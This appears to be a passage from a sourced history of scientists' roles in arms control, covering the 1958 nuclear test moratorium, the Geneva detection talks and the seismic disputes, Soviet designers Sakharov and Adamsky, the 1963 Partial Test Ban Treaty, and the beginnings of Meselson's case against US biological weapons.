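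Rabi had not given Eisenhower the idea of freezing the American lead in weapons, but Herken's notes suggest that Rabi had influenced the president earlier. In August 1956 Eisenhower told Strauss that the country could accept a test ban, because Rabi had assured him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. The October meeting gave Eisenhower a technical reason to act quickly and a request he could easily grant.

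### Scientists who answered to the president

Until that autumn Strauss had dominated the advice that reached the president on nuclear weapons. Teller and York both worked at the AEC's laboratories. In *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, Strauss (1957) recorded that Eisenhower had discussed the next year's tests with Dulles on 9 August, but had sent for Strauss because he did not want to decide without hearing Strauss's view.

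In mid-October Rabi had urged Eisenhower to appoint his own science adviser. The president chose Killian, the head of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in November. He also moved Rabi's committee into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Killian was an administrator rather than a scientist, but he could attend the National Security Council and bring in the scientists needed for a decision.

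PSAC's members came mostly from universities and industry, and they answered to the president. They included York and Bethe, who had both worked on weapons. Bethe had helped to design the hydrogen bomb after opposing it. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) listed its main activities since November 1957, and most concerned stronger defences, such as better missile fuels, early warning and submarine detection. This probably made it harder for generals to dismiss the committee's advice on tests as the work of pacifists.

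At the National Security Council on 6 January 1958, Dulles complained that American tests were damaging the country's reputation and that the United Nations might soon condemn them. A PSAC panel had just recommended studying what each side would lose by stopping tests and whether either could catch the other cheating. Killian offered to arrange the study, and Eisenhower approved it ten weeks after Rabi had asked for one.

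### The Bethe working group

The study went to a working group under Bethe. The council asked it what the United States would lose by stopping tests on particular dates, what the Soviet Union would lose, and whether anyone could monitor a halt, and with what system. Killian repeated these questions in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Transmittal of Report* (1958). The group's remit did not include whether the country should stop. Nine of its eleven members worked for the armed services, the Pentagon, the AEC or the weapons laboratories, so the department heads who would have to accept the findings had their own people in the group.

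The group reported on 27 March 1958. Foreign Relations of the United States published the declassified text as *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, with many of the explosive yields censored. The group found that existing American instruments could detect and identify Soviet tests of ten kilotons or more on the surface and in the air. To cover underground tests as well, the United States would need about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, immediate access for inspectors to suspicious sites, and occasional flights over both countries. Building this system would take about two years.

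Even then, some earthquakes would look like bombs. The Soviet Union and China had about 2,500 earth tremors a year above a certain size. With good stations, seismologists could recognise 88 per cent of them as natural, which left about 300 in doubt. For larger tremors, the number in doubt fell to about 35. The CIA's member thought that far fewer stations would do, because a system did not have to catch every test as long as Soviet leaders could not be confident of escaping detection.

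The group compared the two countries' weapons and could not agree on whether stopping tests would be a net military advantage. After Hardtack, the test series that the United States was about to begin in the Pacific, the Americans would lead in nearly every class of warhead. If both countries kept testing, the Russians would improve faster because they were further behind, and the two would end up roughly equal. But by the end of 1958 the Soviet Union would probably have warheads for most of its main military needs, while the Americans still wanted lighter ones for submarine-launched missiles and missile defence.

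Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, wrote that the panel had more or less unanimously favoured a halt in the near future. They had interviewed many of the participants but could not read the report, which was still secret. Bethe did favour a halt, and people recalling the episode eight years later may have attributed his opinion to the group.

Bethe briefed the National Security Council in early April. About 40 of the 45 minutes went to the military balance and only five to detection. Bethe later recalled that most of the cabinet officers and generals listened in "stony silence" and that only Dulles asked questions.

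### From Puerto Rico to Dulles's memorandum

PSAC met at Ramey Air Force Base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April to take up the question that Bethe's group had left open. It concluded that the United States would keep its technical superiority for at least several years if testing stopped, but would lose it if testing continued. It therefore advised seeking a properly monitored agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack. Bethe later explained that the committee had not tried to stop Hardtack itself because the AEC and the Pentagon would never have accepted that.

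When Dulles met his advisers on 26 April, Killian argued this case against Strauss and Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Strauss said the country still needed clean warheads because its defensive missiles would explode over its own cities. Killian replied that PSAC had examined this and found that even if the United States fired every warhead its missile defence was likely to need, the radiation would stay below the danger point. He also doubted that marginal improvements justified another five years of tests. Dulles asked whether anyone wanted such refinements "at the cost of moral isolation of the United States".

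The memorandum Dulles sent Eisenhower on 30 April, in a collection of declassified State Department papers, is the best evidence of what the scientists contributed. Dulles recommended a conditional suspension after the tests then under way. Killian, he wrote, had made a "persuasive case" that further tests would do more for Soviet weapons than for American ones. But Dulles based his recommendation mainly on politics, because the military gains from more tests looked slight and the political losses could be serious. His advisers also hoped that an early announcement would relieve the pressure for a summit with Khrushchev.

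### The Geneva Conference of Experts

The Soviet Union had meanwhile finished an unusually intense series of tests on 22 March and announced on 31 March that it would stop testing if others did too. Eisenhower called this a gimmick. On 8 April he replied to Khrushchev by repeating an older American proposal that technical experts first study how to monitor a halt. Dulles, who apparently drafted the letter, thought the Soviets were very unlikely to accept and expected a propaganda advantage either way.

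Khrushchev at first refused. Eisenhower repeated the offer on 28 April in a letter that the State Department sent without consulting the Pentagon or the AEC, and Khrushchev accepted. Nobody in Washington had worked out what the government would do if the experts agreed.

The conference opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met counterparts from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, a PSAC member whom colleagues regarded as neutral on a test ban, led the Western side. The physicist Robert Bacher, also from PSAC, and Lawrence joined him. Strauss had proposed Lawrence after others objected to Teller. Lawrence surprised Bethe by supporting the talks wholeheartedly, but he fell ill during them and died in August. Yevgeni Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet delegation, which included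 a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The Americans brought only junior diplomats, because Dulles had told the delegation to treat its work as "a purely scientific technical job".

The experts went through the available methods of detection one by one.

| Method | What the instruments pick up | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acoustic | Pressure waves in the air or the sea | Wind and other noise hide small explosions |
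| Radio | The electromagnetic pulse from the explosion | Lightning gives off similar pulses |
| Radioactive debris | Particles in the air, collected on the ground or by aircraft | Debris drifts slowly, and flights may cross Soviet territory |
| Seismic | Shaking of the ground | Small earthquakes look like underground explosions |

The two sides agreed easily about sound waves and radio signals. The dispute over debris was really about sovereignty. Western scientists wanted aircraft to collect samples because this was faster and more sensitive, while the Soviet side thought ground stations were enough. They settled on flights mainly over the oceans. If a flight had to cross a country, that country would use its own aircraft on a route fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board.

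Underground explosions were the hardest to identify. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so every station should record an outward first movement. An earthquake usually pushes outward in some directions and pulls inward in others. Seismologists can tell the two apart if enough stations record the first movement clearly, but background noise may hide it at a distant station. The Western experts had data from only one deep underground nuclear test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957. Seismic stations up to about 650 miles away had detected it, as had two more distant ones. Investigators knew exactly where it had taken place but still needed more than two months to find radioactive material.

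The number of control posts depended on the smallest explosion they had to identify, and Washington had never chosen a threshold. The lowest estimate given to the Senate that spring was ten posts on Soviet territory, while one leading seismologist thought that even a hundred might miss explosions of two kilotons. Choosing the threshold meant deciding how much cheating the country could tolerate, and officials left that political judgement to Fisk's delegation.

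The experts signed an agreed report on 21 August. They proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land around the world and about ten on ships. The network would have a good chance of identifying explosions down to about one kiloton in the lower atmosphere and about five kilotons underground. Each year it would be unable to distinguish 20 to 100 earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion from nuclear tests, and inspectors could visit those sites. The Soviet government had thus accepted, at least on paper, that foreigners might inspect its territory.

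### The offer and the halt

Killian's staff had expected this result and were preparing to use it. *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster* forwarded their papers to the White House while the experts were still meeting. The staff warned that if the conference agreed on a system and the United States then refused to seek a ban, other countries would accuse it of bad faith, even though it had said the talks committed it to nothing. They also argued that the successful Hardtack tests had met essentially all the important military requirements.

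Opponents of a complete halt looked for a compromise. On 30 July John McCone, who had just succeeded Strauss at the AEC, passed the State Department a message from Libby and Teller, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States (1958). The two scientists suggested either limiting each country to one megaton of fission fallout a year or banning all fallout beyond the test site, which would leave everyone free to test underground. They feared that public opinion would otherwise force the government to stop testing completely.

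Eisenhower chose the complete halt, for a limited time. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, he offered to begin negotiating a permanent ban on 31 October and to stop American tests for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did not test. Britain made the same offer. Officials also considered a nine-month pause, but Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the objection that the United States would seem to be stopping only until it was ready for its next series of tests.

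All three countries used the remaining weeks to test. The Americans carried out a hurried series in Nevada that ended on 30 October, and the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower kept to the American pause anyway, and none of the three tested again until September 1961. No treaty required the moratorium, and none of the control posts in the proposed network existed yet.

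### Why Eisenhower agreed

Dulles had reached the same conclusion as the scientists, but for political reasons. In late March, expecting the Soviet announcement, he had proposed that the United States stop testing first. Strauss and Quarles replied that Hardtack would bring important military gains. PSAC's members, including Bethe, agreed with them about that series, and the proposal went no further. A month later Dulles recommended stopping after Hardtack, with PSAC's conclusion to support him. This suggests that he had needed a military argument as well as a political one to overcome the Pentagon's objections. But by then the Soviet Union had also publicly stopped testing, and the United States would be giving up less because Hardtack was going ahead.

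World opinion probably explains why American officials wanted to stop testing. Dulles told his advisers that without some move toward reducing arms, the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years. Fear of fallout was a large part of world opinion, so Rotblat and Pauling may have affected policy through foreign voters and newspapers even though their estimates did not convince the White House. The Soviet Union made the problem more pressing by halting its own tests, which lost it little because it had just finished a series.

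The strongest evidence of the scientists' influence comes from their opponents. Strauss (1958), in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, noted on 10 December that Teller had called Rabi, Bethe and Bacher the "prime movers of test suspension". Teller feared that if he wrote to the president, the White House staff would send the letter to Killian and Eisenhower would get at most "a brief and disparaging version". Strauss, who had brought Teller into the president's office eighteen months earlier, thought this was probably right.

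Without PSAC, Eisenhower would probably still have made some offer on testing in 1958, perhaps a limit on fallout like the one Libby and Teller proposed. PSAC made a complete halt look militarily safe. Truman's advisers in 1949 had not been able to say convincingly what would happen if the Russians went ahead, but Killian could tell Eisenhower that further tests would help the Russians more than the Americans, and that a monitoring system would probably catch the Russians if they cheated.

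Teller attacked that second assurance, which rested largely on a single explosion, Rainier. He told Strauss in December that the Geneva delegation had misjudged how well instruments could detect underground tests, and that the autumn tests in Nevada showed explosions as large as 20 kilotons could go undetected. The government's seismologists were already revising the Geneva figures for earthquakes, and Livermore and its allies would soon argue that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern.

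## The Partial Test Ban and the Soviet bomb designers, 1959–1963

Negotiations on a permanent test ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the diplomats started from the experts' report. Nearly five years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests. They had never agreed on how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate each year.

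### Explosions and earthquakes

A tremor that began deeper than anyone can drill must be natural. For shallow tremors, the experts of 1958 relied mainly on first motion, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion first pushes the ground outward at every station, so one clear inward movement is enough to show that a tremor was natural. If no station records one, inspectors may have to go to the site and look for radioactive material.

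If noise hides a slight outward push, a seismologist may mistake the inward swing that follows for the start of the signal, and so identify an explosion as an earthquake.

The experts had only the Rainier explosion to work from. Just before the moratorium began, American engineers set off two larger explosions in the same kind of rock in Nevada: Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at 19. According to Jacobson and Stein, government seismologists concluded from these tests that the first motion had to be three times as strong as the noise for a reliable reading, rather than twice as strong. They also concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude, a logarithmic measure of a tremor's strength, partly by ignoring three nearby stations that had not recorded it. They lowered the figure from 4.25 to 4.06. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the lower figure meant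 that more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of any given size.

The estimates of how many earthquakes a year could pass for an explosion of five kilotons or more, on land worldwide, rose quickly.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Unidentified earthquakes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1958 | Conference of Experts | 20–100 |
| 5 January 1959 | American paper given to the Geneva negotiators | At least 200–1,000 |
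| 28 January 1959 | Carl Romney, US Air Force seismologist, to the Senate | 700–3,000 |
| March 1959 | Berkner Panel, which Killian had appointed to improve the system | 1,500, or 300 with better stations |

The Berkner Panel proposed better stations, each with 100 seismometers instead of 10, that would use other signs besides first motion. Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet negotiator, refused to discuss the new figures and accused the West of trying to wreck the conference or open the way for spies.

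Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the Air Force office that estimated Soviet earthquakes had put the number of small ones too high. Its estimates came from records made in 1932 and 1936. Soviet scientists were right to challenge the numbers, but the American work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. In 1962 officials cut their estimate of the yearly number of shallow Soviet earthquakes as strong as a two-kiloton explosion from about 600 to 170.

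The president's advisers might have caught this sooner if they had included more seismologists. Bethe's working group had none, and PSAC did not appoint one until 1962. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who advised the White House on detection, told Congress in 1960 that the uncertainty about small earthquakes was larger than the change caused by the new data, and that the data's importance "has been overemphasized".

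### The big hole

Teller doubted that any control system could be reliable, and he asked scientists at Livermore and at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, how a clever violator might escape detection. Some of their ideas were fanciful, such as firing a bomb inside an expandable container shaped like a lung. But Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, returned to the idea of firing the bomb in a large underground cavity, which Bethe had dismissed at Geneva the previous summer.

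A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it when it explodes and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb is in the middle of a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads through the empty space before it pushes on the walls. The pressure is then too low to break the rock, which flexes slightly and springs back. Much less of the energy travels away as seismic waves, an effect called decoupling.

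Latter estimated that a suitable cavity would weaken the signal by a factor of 300. A 10-kiloton explosion would then look like one of about 33 tons, far below the five-kiloton minimum that the Geneva network could identify. The cavity for that test would need to be a sphere 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground. Its volume must grow in proportion to the explosion, so a 100-kiloton test would need a sphere about 775 feet across and would look like 333 tons.

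Digging the smaller of these two spheres would mean removing about 24 million cubic feet of rock without foreign intelligence noticing. Many scientists doubted that anyone could do it, or would pay for it. But when Latter presented his theory to PSAC in January 1959, the members, including Bethe, accepted the physics at once. Bethe later calculated that the reduction might be as much as 700-fold.

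The government kept the theory of decoupling secret until the end of 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. The Berkner Panel's public report mentioned only a reduction of "ten or more", an understatement that Jacobson and Stein call grossly misleading. Opponents of a ban worried more about decoupling than about the earthquake figures, but they had to argue from the figures in public, and supporters could not publicly answer the decoupling argument.

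Killian told Eisenhower in the spring of 1959 that monitoring could never be perfect and could at best make cheating very expensive and very uncertain. In the *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*, he suggested starting with a ban on atmospheric tests, which would require few or no inspectors, and extending it as detection improved. On 13 April Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union something similar. Khrushchev rejected it and held out for a complete ban, but indicated that he could accept a fixed number of inspections a year.

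### Scientists divide by country

American, British and Soviet scientists met again in Geneva at the end of 1959 to review the new evidence. Fisk and Fedorov, who had reached agreement in the summer of 1958, again led the two main delegations. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) describes how the Americans and the Russians disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data.

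The Soviet scientists objected that the Nevada stations had not used the instruments that the 1958 report recommended. The delegates then discovered that the English and Russian texts of that report differed on this point. The Americans built a seismograph to the Soviet specification and set it up in Oklahoma beside one of their own. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the Soviet version showed the first motion much less clearly. The Soviet delegation did not change its position.

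The two sides also calculated magnitudes differently. Readings varied widely between stations. The Americans averaged all of them, while the Russians left out the extremes. The Americans concluded that more earthquakes would resemble a given explosion than the 1958 report had estimated, and the Russians concluded that fewer would. The British scientists supported most of the American findings, but not those on magnitudes and the number of earthquakes.

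Latter and Bethe presented the theory of decoupling together. Bethe later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the argument implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. After several discussions, the Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The only experiments at that point were small British ones with TNT.

The last dispute was over which tremors inspectors should be allowed to visit. The Americans calculated that the Soviet criteria would have classified both Logan and Blanca as earthquakes. Fedorov complained that the American criteria would leave most tremors under suspicion. The meeting ended on 18 December with separate reports, and Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts". Jacobson and Stein think the Soviet scientists had political instructions and that the Americans had set political limits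 for themselves. Fisk's team knew that the Senate would study whatever they signed, and Fisk said they had been as "conservative as we could".

In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban that would leave out small underground tests, with about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The two sides were moving closer when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. The negotiations continued but made little progress.

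### Kurchatov and Sakharov object

Some Soviet bomb designers wanted the tests to stop. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who had directed the Soviet nuclear programme since 1943, warned in a 1954 article with colleagues that about 100 hydrogen bombs could make life on earth impossible. According to PBS's *Scientists and Mathematicians in the U.S.S.R*, he and Sakharov began to argue against further testing after they watched the first Soviet two-stage bomb explode in 1955.

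In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write an article attacking the American "clean bomb", and Sakharov calculated how many people such a bomb would kill. Neutrons from any hydrogen bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, which remains in the atmosphere and in living things for thousands of years. He assumed, as Pauling did, that even the smallest dose of radiation causes some cancers and genetic damage. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* gives his estimate as 6,600 deaths over 8,000 years for each megaton exploded. His memoirs give 10,000, which probably includes deaths from other kinds of fallout. These deaths would be few compared with those from other causes, but Sakharov argued that scientists were as responsible for people not yet born as for the living.

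Khrushchev personally approved the popular version of Sakharov's article. It appeared in a magazine for foreign readers in the summer of 1958, when the Soviet Union had stopped testing and the United States had not. Sakharov's estimate suited Soviet propaganda at the time, so its publication is poor evidence that the estimate had changed Khrushchev's mind.

By September Khrushchev was preparing to test again. Sakharov brought Kurchatov a list of ways to avoid testing, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces from Sakharov's memoirs. Sakharov proposed that the Soviet Union wait at least a year, redesign its new weapons so that they could enter service untested, and invest in computers and laboratory models that could replace test explosions. Kurchatov agreed and flew to Yalta, where Khrushchev was on holiday. Khrushchev rejected the proposals, and Sakharov heard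 that Khrushchev never trusted Kurchatov again. Kurchatov died in 1960.

### The note of 1961 and the duplicate test of 1962

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told the weapons scientists at a Kremlin meeting that tests would resume. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would harm the disarmament talks and help the Americans improve their weapons. In 1958 Killian had made the same argument from the American side, telling Eisenhower's officials that more tests would help the Russians. Sakharov had only his reputation to support his argument, whereas Killian had a committee and a classified study.

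Khrushchev answered at dinner, in front of the other guests. According to the Sakharov Archive's biography *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* (sakharov.space), he spoke for half an hour or more and grew red in the face. He said that Sakharov had moved from science into politics, and that he himself would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin.

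Sakharov went on working. He led the design of the largest bomb ever exploded, but halved its planned yield of 100 megatons to reduce radioactive contamination. The Soviet Union tested it on 30 October 1961. The following March, Khrushchev gave him his third Hero of Socialist Labour medal.

In September 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a single test on technical grounds. Two rival laboratories, his own and one in the Urals, had designed warheads of almost equal power, and he thought that testing both would kill people for nothing. He failed to persuade Yefim Slavsky, the minister of Medium Machine Building. He then offered the director of the other laboratory a bargain in which his own laboratory would give up its test. The Urals warhead exploded with the expected force on 25 September, but it was somewhat heavier than Sakharov's, and the ministry scheduled the second test anyway. Sakharov telephoned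 Khrushchev. Slavsky secretly moved the test forward by several hours, and the bomb exploded before anyone could intervene.

Sakharov wrote that he put his face on his desk and wept. He had direct access to the Soviet leader and knew more about the warheads than almost anyone, yet he could not stop a test he considered redundant. The military would probably have wanted proof that the lighter warhead worked, so the second test was less pointless to them than to him.

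### Seven inspections or three

The Cuban missile crisis came a month later. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The United States reduced its demand to seven early in 1963. Jerome Wiesner, by then President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, thought five would be enough, because a government planning to cheat could not be sure which tremors the inspectors would choose. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was reportedly willing to accept six.

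Wiesner narrowed the disagreement over the number of inspections but could not end it. Khrushchev refused to discuss how inspectors would work until the West accepted his number, and Kennedy had less and less room to compromise. In March Romney told Congress that the proposed system would generally miss explosions below 20 kilotons in loose soil, even without decoupling. The Joint Chiefs said that seven inspections would not deter cheating. A survey by one senator's staff in May found that at most 57 senators would support the American proposal for a complete ban, ten fewer than a treaty needed. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a complete ban with any number of inspections.

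The scientific dispute was only part of why the complete ban failed. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". The two sides were closest before the U-2 affair, and better earthquake figures in 1959 might have led to an agreement then. By 1963, better figures would probably not have been enough.

### Adamsky's proposal

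In the spring of 1963 Viktor Adamsky, a theoretical physicist who worked under Sakharov, suggested that the Soviet Union propose a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. This would end nearly all fallout, and each side could check the other's compliance from outside its borders. Adamsky set out the case in a memorandum to Khrushchev. Sakharov took the idea to Slavsky, the minister who had deceived him over the duplicate test, and urged him to pass it on.

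Western leaders had already proposed a similar partial test ban to Khrushchev. Eisenhower did so in 1959, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did so in 1961, and their governments presented a draft treaty in August 1962. Soviet scientists told a 1959 meeting that their country had never exploded a bomb underground, so a partial ban then would have favoured the Americans, who knew how to test that way. The later recommendation came from Soviet bomb designers, which may have reassured officials that weapons work could continue.

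Institutions that commemorate Sakharov credit him with more influence than either he or Adamsky claimed. sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist* attributes the breakthrough to his convincing Khrushchev, and the American Institute of Physics says that he finally persuaded the Soviet leadership. Sakharov and Adamsky both wrote their accounts long after the event. Sakharov wrote that he was proud of his "contribution" to the treaty, and Adamsky's *Dear Mr. Krushchev* (under the spelling Adamskii) describes an attempt by a group of worried colleagues to influence Soviet policy.

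### Why Khrushchev accepted

Historians usually explain the treaty without crediting Sakharov or Adamsky. Von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, covers Sakharov's failed appeal of 1961 and then credits the Cuban crisis with sobering both governments. Burr and Montford also emphasise the crisis, together with Kennedy's diplomacy and the Soviet quarrel with China. Their evidence is mostly American and unlikely to include an internal memorandum from the Soviet weapons ministry, so their silence about Adamsky is only weak evidence that he had no influence.

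Kennedy's best-known contribution was his speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He called for a new attitude to the Soviet Union and promised that the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests unless other countries did. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. But two days before the speech, he had already agreed to receive American and British negotiators. On the day Kennedy spoke, Harold Wilson, the leader of the British opposition, told reporters in Moscow that Khrushchev had made him fairly hopeful about a partial ban. Khrushchev was therefore probably leaning toward one before he heard Kennedy.

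China gave Khrushchev another reason to want a treaty. The Chinese leaders were building a bomb and accused Moscow of conspiring with the West. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate them. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, for the first time without also demanding a halt to underground tests. The Soviet party published its grievances against the Chinese on 14 July, and the test ban talks opened in Moscow the next day.

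The Americans brought Frank Press, a seismologist, in case a complete ban was still possible. Their hosts told them that every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy. The negotiators agreed on a partial treaty in ten days, and ministers signed it on 5 August.

Adamsky's proposal came before Khrushchev changed his position and matched what he did, so it may have had some influence. But Washington and London had already made Khrushchev the same offer, and it was the only kind of ban he could sign without admitting inspectors. He would probably have accepted it without the designers' advice, though their support may have made the decision easier to defend inside the Soviet government.

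### Teller, the Joint Chiefs and the Senate

Teller testified against the treaty before two Senate committees in August. He argued that the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn more about the effects of nuclear weapons, to check that its existing weapons worked, and to develop missile defences. John Foster, then director of Livermore, also thought the treaty disadvantageous on military and technical grounds.

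The senators also heard from weapons scientists who supported the treaty. Norris Bradbury, who directed Los Alamos, said that vigorous underground testing could keep the risks small. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research and a former director of Livermore, supported the treaty despite his former colleagues' opposition. York, Bethe, Rabi and Pauling supported it too. Teller could no longer claim to speak for the weapons laboratories, as he had in Eisenhower's office in 1957.

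The Joint Chiefs' opinion mattered more to the Senate. They had opposed Kennedy's proposed complete ban, but said that the military disadvantages of the partial treaty were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable" if the government adopted certain safeguards. Eisenhower endorsed the treaty on the same condition. On 11 September Kennedy wrote to the Senate's leaders promising to continue underground tests "vigorously", to remain ready to test in the atmosphere if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, to improve the detection of foreign tests, and to keep the weapons laboratories strong. Two days later the Atomic Energy Commission set off two explosions under Nevada, one reportedly of a megaton.

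The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. Teller had opposed it, but to win approval the Kennedy administration had committed to much of the testing he wanted.

### Less fallout, more tests

The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, which was a large change. More nuclear weapons had gone off in 1962 than in any earlier year, and fallout had reached its highest level. The Soviet series in the autumn of 1961 alone totaled nearly 200 megatons, which by Sakharov's higher estimate would eventually cause almost two million deaths.

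Sakharov believed that the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, and possibly millions. That estimate depends on his assumption about the harm from tiny doses of radiation and on how long the three governments would have kept testing at the pace of 1961 and 1962. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public health success, although France later conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and China conducted 23.

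The treaty did not slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before it, nearly all of them underground, and their designers continued to develop new warheads. Kennedy had hoped that a test ban would discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons, but China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty's preamble committed its three sponsors to seek an end to all tests. When the United Nations discussed the subject that autumn, both Washington and Moscow avoided specific instructions to negotiate one, apparently because neither wanted to reopen the argument over inspections.

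## How the United States gave up biological and toxin weapons, 1963–1970

The test ban of August 1963 covered only nuclear weapons. The United States was also preparing to use disease as a weapon, and that summer the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson came to Washington to work on arms control and began to ask why. Nixon ended the programme, renouncing biological weapons in November 1969 and toxins in February 1970, and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The surviving papers document these decisions unusually well. They show that Meselson's advice reached the White House and that the Secretary of Defense wanted much the same result for his own reasons.

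### What the army had

The army began making biological weapons during the Second World War at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland. By the 1960s it also had a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and had run field trials in Utah and over the Pacific. Some of its weapons, such as anthrax and tularaemia bacteria, could kill. Others, such as the microbes that cause Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, would make people too ill to fight for days or weeks but kill few of them. An aircraft or ship would release the germs as a fine mist upwind of the target, and people would breathe them in without noticing.

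In November 1969, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the United States held pounds of biological agents, not tons, according to meeting minutes reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014). He said that the agents and their delivery systems cost about $7 million a year, and that four-fifths of the programme was research, development and testing. He added that the plant at Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but that reopening it after a closure would take two or three years. His description of the stockpile was accurate only for the lethal agents. The stocks that the army destroyed in 1971 and 1972 included about 1,000 pounds of dried anthrax and tularaemia bacteria, but also about 10,000 gallons of liquid incapacitating agents.

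The army's stock of toxins was even smaller, with less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins, 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, and some obsolete rifle bullets filled with botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism.

The government had not decided what its weapons program was for. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but never ratified it. Roosevelt had promised not to use poison gas first, and Eisenhower had allowed commanders to plan for chemical and biological weapons in a general war if the president approved. In the autumn of 1969 the staff of the National Security Council told Kissinger that there was no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons.

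### Meselson's question at Fort Detrick

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress had created in 1961, hired Meselson as a consultant for the summer of 1963. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who advised the White House, had recommended him. The agency first asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He decided he had nothing useful to add and asked to work instead on chemical and biological weapons, which hardly anyone there was studying.

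Meselson had a security clearance, so he could visit Fort Detrick. As he told the story decades later, an officer showed him a seven-storey building where the army made anthrax spores. Meselson asked why the army made them, and the officer said that anthrax would be a much cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. On the way back to Washington, Meselson realised that its low cost was the best reason not to make it.

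He argued that germ weapons would add almost nothing to American power, because the country's nuclear weapons could already destroy any enemy's cities. Very few countries could afford nuclear weapons, which gave the United States an advantage. If it paid its scientists to make germ weapons reliable, they would do the hardest part of the work for other countries and show that it could be done. Poorer countries could then threaten American cities at little cost, and the United States would lose its advantage.

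Officials could accept Meselson's argument against biological weapons without sharing his moral views. Unlike the argument against the hydrogen bomb, it did not depend on what the Soviet Union would do, because American nuclear weapons would deter a Soviet biological attack whether or not the United States had biological weapons of its own.

Meselson wrote papers for the arms control agency and talked to officials, but for six years no president ordered a review, so there was no decision for his papers to inform. In 1966 he and John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist, organised a petition to President Lyndon Johnson. They objected to American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and asked Johnson to review policy on all chemical and biological weapons and to declare that the United States would not use them first. About 5,000 scientists signed. In February 1967 the organisers took the petition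 to Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, whose office sent the president memoranda on biological weapons and on the petition. Johnson never made the declaration. The war had made the subject harder, since any general promise about gas invited questions about the army's conduct in Vietnam.

### How well Meselson knew Kissinger

Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor of government, became Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969. By Meselson's later account, Kissinger soon asked him what to do about chemical and biological weapons, and Meselson offered to write some papers.

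Letters from the time suggest that Meselson and Kissinger were not close friends at Harvard, though people have often explained Meselson's access by an old friendship. On 26 November 1969 the New York Times described Meselson as Kissinger's close friend and neighbour in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger that day that he would be glad if it were true, "but I don't even know where you lived in Cambridge". When the University of Chicago asked Kissinger about Meselson for an award in October 1970, he replied that, "somewhat ironically", he had seen more of Meselson since coming to Washington than he had at Harvard. Meselson's later account is closer to these letters than to the newspaper's. In an email to the historian Niall Ferguson, quoted in *Kissinger*, Meselson (2010) called himself a friend and informal consultant during the reviews, "on the periphery".

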